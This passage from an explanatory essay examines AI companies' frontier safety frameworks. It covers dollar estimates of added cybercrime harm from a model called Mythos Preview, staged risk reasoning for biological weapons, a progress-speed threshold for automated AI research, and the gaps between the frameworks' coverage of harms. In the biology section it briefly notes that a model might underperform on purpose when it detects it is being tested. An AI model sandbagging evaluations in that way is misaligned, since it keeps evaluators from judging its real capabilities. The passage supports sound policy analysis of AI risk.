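The calculation could also be too low, because it assumes that only the extra attackers use the AI. If the existing attackers used it too and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, they would cause another $20 billion of harm, for a total of $32 billion. Plausible assumptions therefore give estimates from $1.7 billion to $32 billion for one kind of attack, even without changing the assumed number of attempts or the harm from each.

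### What the total shows about small crimes

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten kinds of attack if anyone could use the model. The figure would be $13.6 billion if cybercrime costs $100 billion a year without AI, and $135.8 billion if it costs $1 trillion. They assume AI does not help defenders. If better defenses prevented three-quarters of the added harm from less sophisticated attacks, the $67.9 billion estimate would fall to $30.7 billion.

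They also estimate how much depends on who can use the model:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only customers the developer has checked | $0.32 billion |
| Only the developer's staff | Under $0.01 billion |

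The differences between these rows are also assumptions, but they show why a capability threshold alone can't measure harm, since the same abilities can lead to very different losses. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer's safeguards would have to cut misuse to about 1.5% of the level under public access. Nobody has shown that any company's safeguards achieve this. The $1 billion figure is only a rough guide, because SB 53 applies it to a single incident, while these are yearly totals.

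About 73% of the added harm comes from less sophisticated crimes such as phishing, simple malware, business email fraud and ransomware attacks on small firms. By this estimate, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm a year. One that completed it in two of ten attempts, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, would add $55.9 billion.

Anterola and colleagues propose that companies add safeguards once a model completes the simulated attack in any of a fixed set of trials. By their figures, that threshold would cover the last $6 billion of the added harm but not the first $49.9 billion. They reply that the threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimates, and that the large share from simple crimes follows from how they divided up the $500 billion. Both points are fair, but if the division is even roughly right, the companies' hacking thresholds focus on the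 most skilled attacks while most of the added harm comes from many small ones.

### Why biology gave no number

The same formula gives no usable result for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to measure how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people a successful one would kill. Experts can estimate these figures, but there is no record of past attacks to correct them. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe what a threshold should look like without giving a number.

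They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply together the chances of getting through each. This shows why an AI system that gives excellent information might add little risk. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning an attack well and a 1% chance of completing the laboratory work. Perfect advice on planning can at most double the chance of overall success, while raising the chance of completing the laboratory work to 10% would multiply it by ten.

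Existing tests mostly measure the information stages, where models already perform very well. Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process and compare people with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 improved people's laboratory plans by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of two that Anthropic had chosen in advance as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance, and a model might also perform below its ability if it detects that it is being tested.

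The multiplication can understate the danger when attackers have alternatives. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation could also make the physical stages easier. Anterola and colleagues cite research in which AI helped non-experts design gene-editing experiments, though none of the work they review shows a complete attack.

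Biological weapons shouldn't rank below cybercrime just because there is no dollar estimate of their harm. A company that tracked only harms it could estimate in dollars would put phishing first and might leave out pandemics. All four companies have thresholds for biological weapons without such an estimate, so they can take a harm seriously without measuring it, although they haven't done so for most diffuse harms.

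### Why AI research needed a different measure

Automated AI research isn't tied to a particular victim or kind of attack. It could make every other risk grow faster than people can respond, and nothing like it has happened before. Anterola and colleagues therefore measure the speed of progress instead of harm. Their threshold is progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

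OpenAI defines its Critical threshold for self-improvement to include progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, while Anthropic's definition includes a doubled rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 15 months' worth of progress instead of three, and twice the normal rate for a year gives 24 months' worth instead of 12.

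They tested the threshold on Mythos Preview, using scores that combine many benchmarks. Anthropic's best model scored 145 in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 after 134 days. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4:

43.6 ÷ 16.4 = 2.7

Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold of five. The same rate would exceed Anthropic's factor of two if it lasted a year and automation was plausibly responsible.

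This threshold is the easiest of the three to check, because anyone with the scores can repeat the calculation. It is also the least closely related to severity, since progress at five times the usual rate could produce new medicines, new weapons or both. The threshold does not reflect what a single model can do next, because progress up to a model's release happened before that model was available to help.

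### Which harms the frameworks can register

The frameworks agree about pandemics and differ about almost everything else:

| Harm | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic from an engineered virus | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cyberattack costing hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes | No threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud that costs many people a little | Only if it needs advanced hacking | No threshold | Only if the expected total is "severe" | Yes, in the 2025 version |
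| Mass manipulation | No, since 2025 | No threshold | Yes | No |
| Wrongful rejections by a shared hiring model | No | No | No | No |
| Gradual loss of influence over government | No | In the definition, but without a threshold | No | No |

Anthropic's definition in the last row is broad but has no practical effect. The "fundamental destabilization of global systems" could easily include citizens losing control of their institutions. But unless a threshold describes a warning sign of that loss, no test result can lead Anthropic to delay a model because of it.

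The companies reply that other policies cover the rest. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many harms that fall below its definition of severe, and it studies bias and emotional well-being. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Its researchers helped with the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, for example. A harm's absence from a framework is therefore poor evidence that the company ignores it. A policy that covered both severe harms, such as pandemics, and minor ones, such as rude answers, might also make it easier to neglect the severe ones.

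But the other policies usually serve a different purpose. A usage policy sets rules for customers, so it can forbid an employer from deliberately using a model to discriminate. It doesn't help when employers follow every rule and the model they share wrongly rejects the same 2,000 people at each of them. Research can reveal that problem, but the company hasn't promised to act on the findings. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release if tests show that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, but nothing in it would require OpenAI to fix a model before release if tests showed that it lowered one group's chance of an interview from 20% to 18%.

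Companies could write such a rule more easily than one for biological weapons. Researchers have already measured how models score job applicants from different groups, and a developer could repeat their tests before each release. The developer would still have to decide how large a gap in scores is too large, but it could do so without knowing what the gap would cost anyone.
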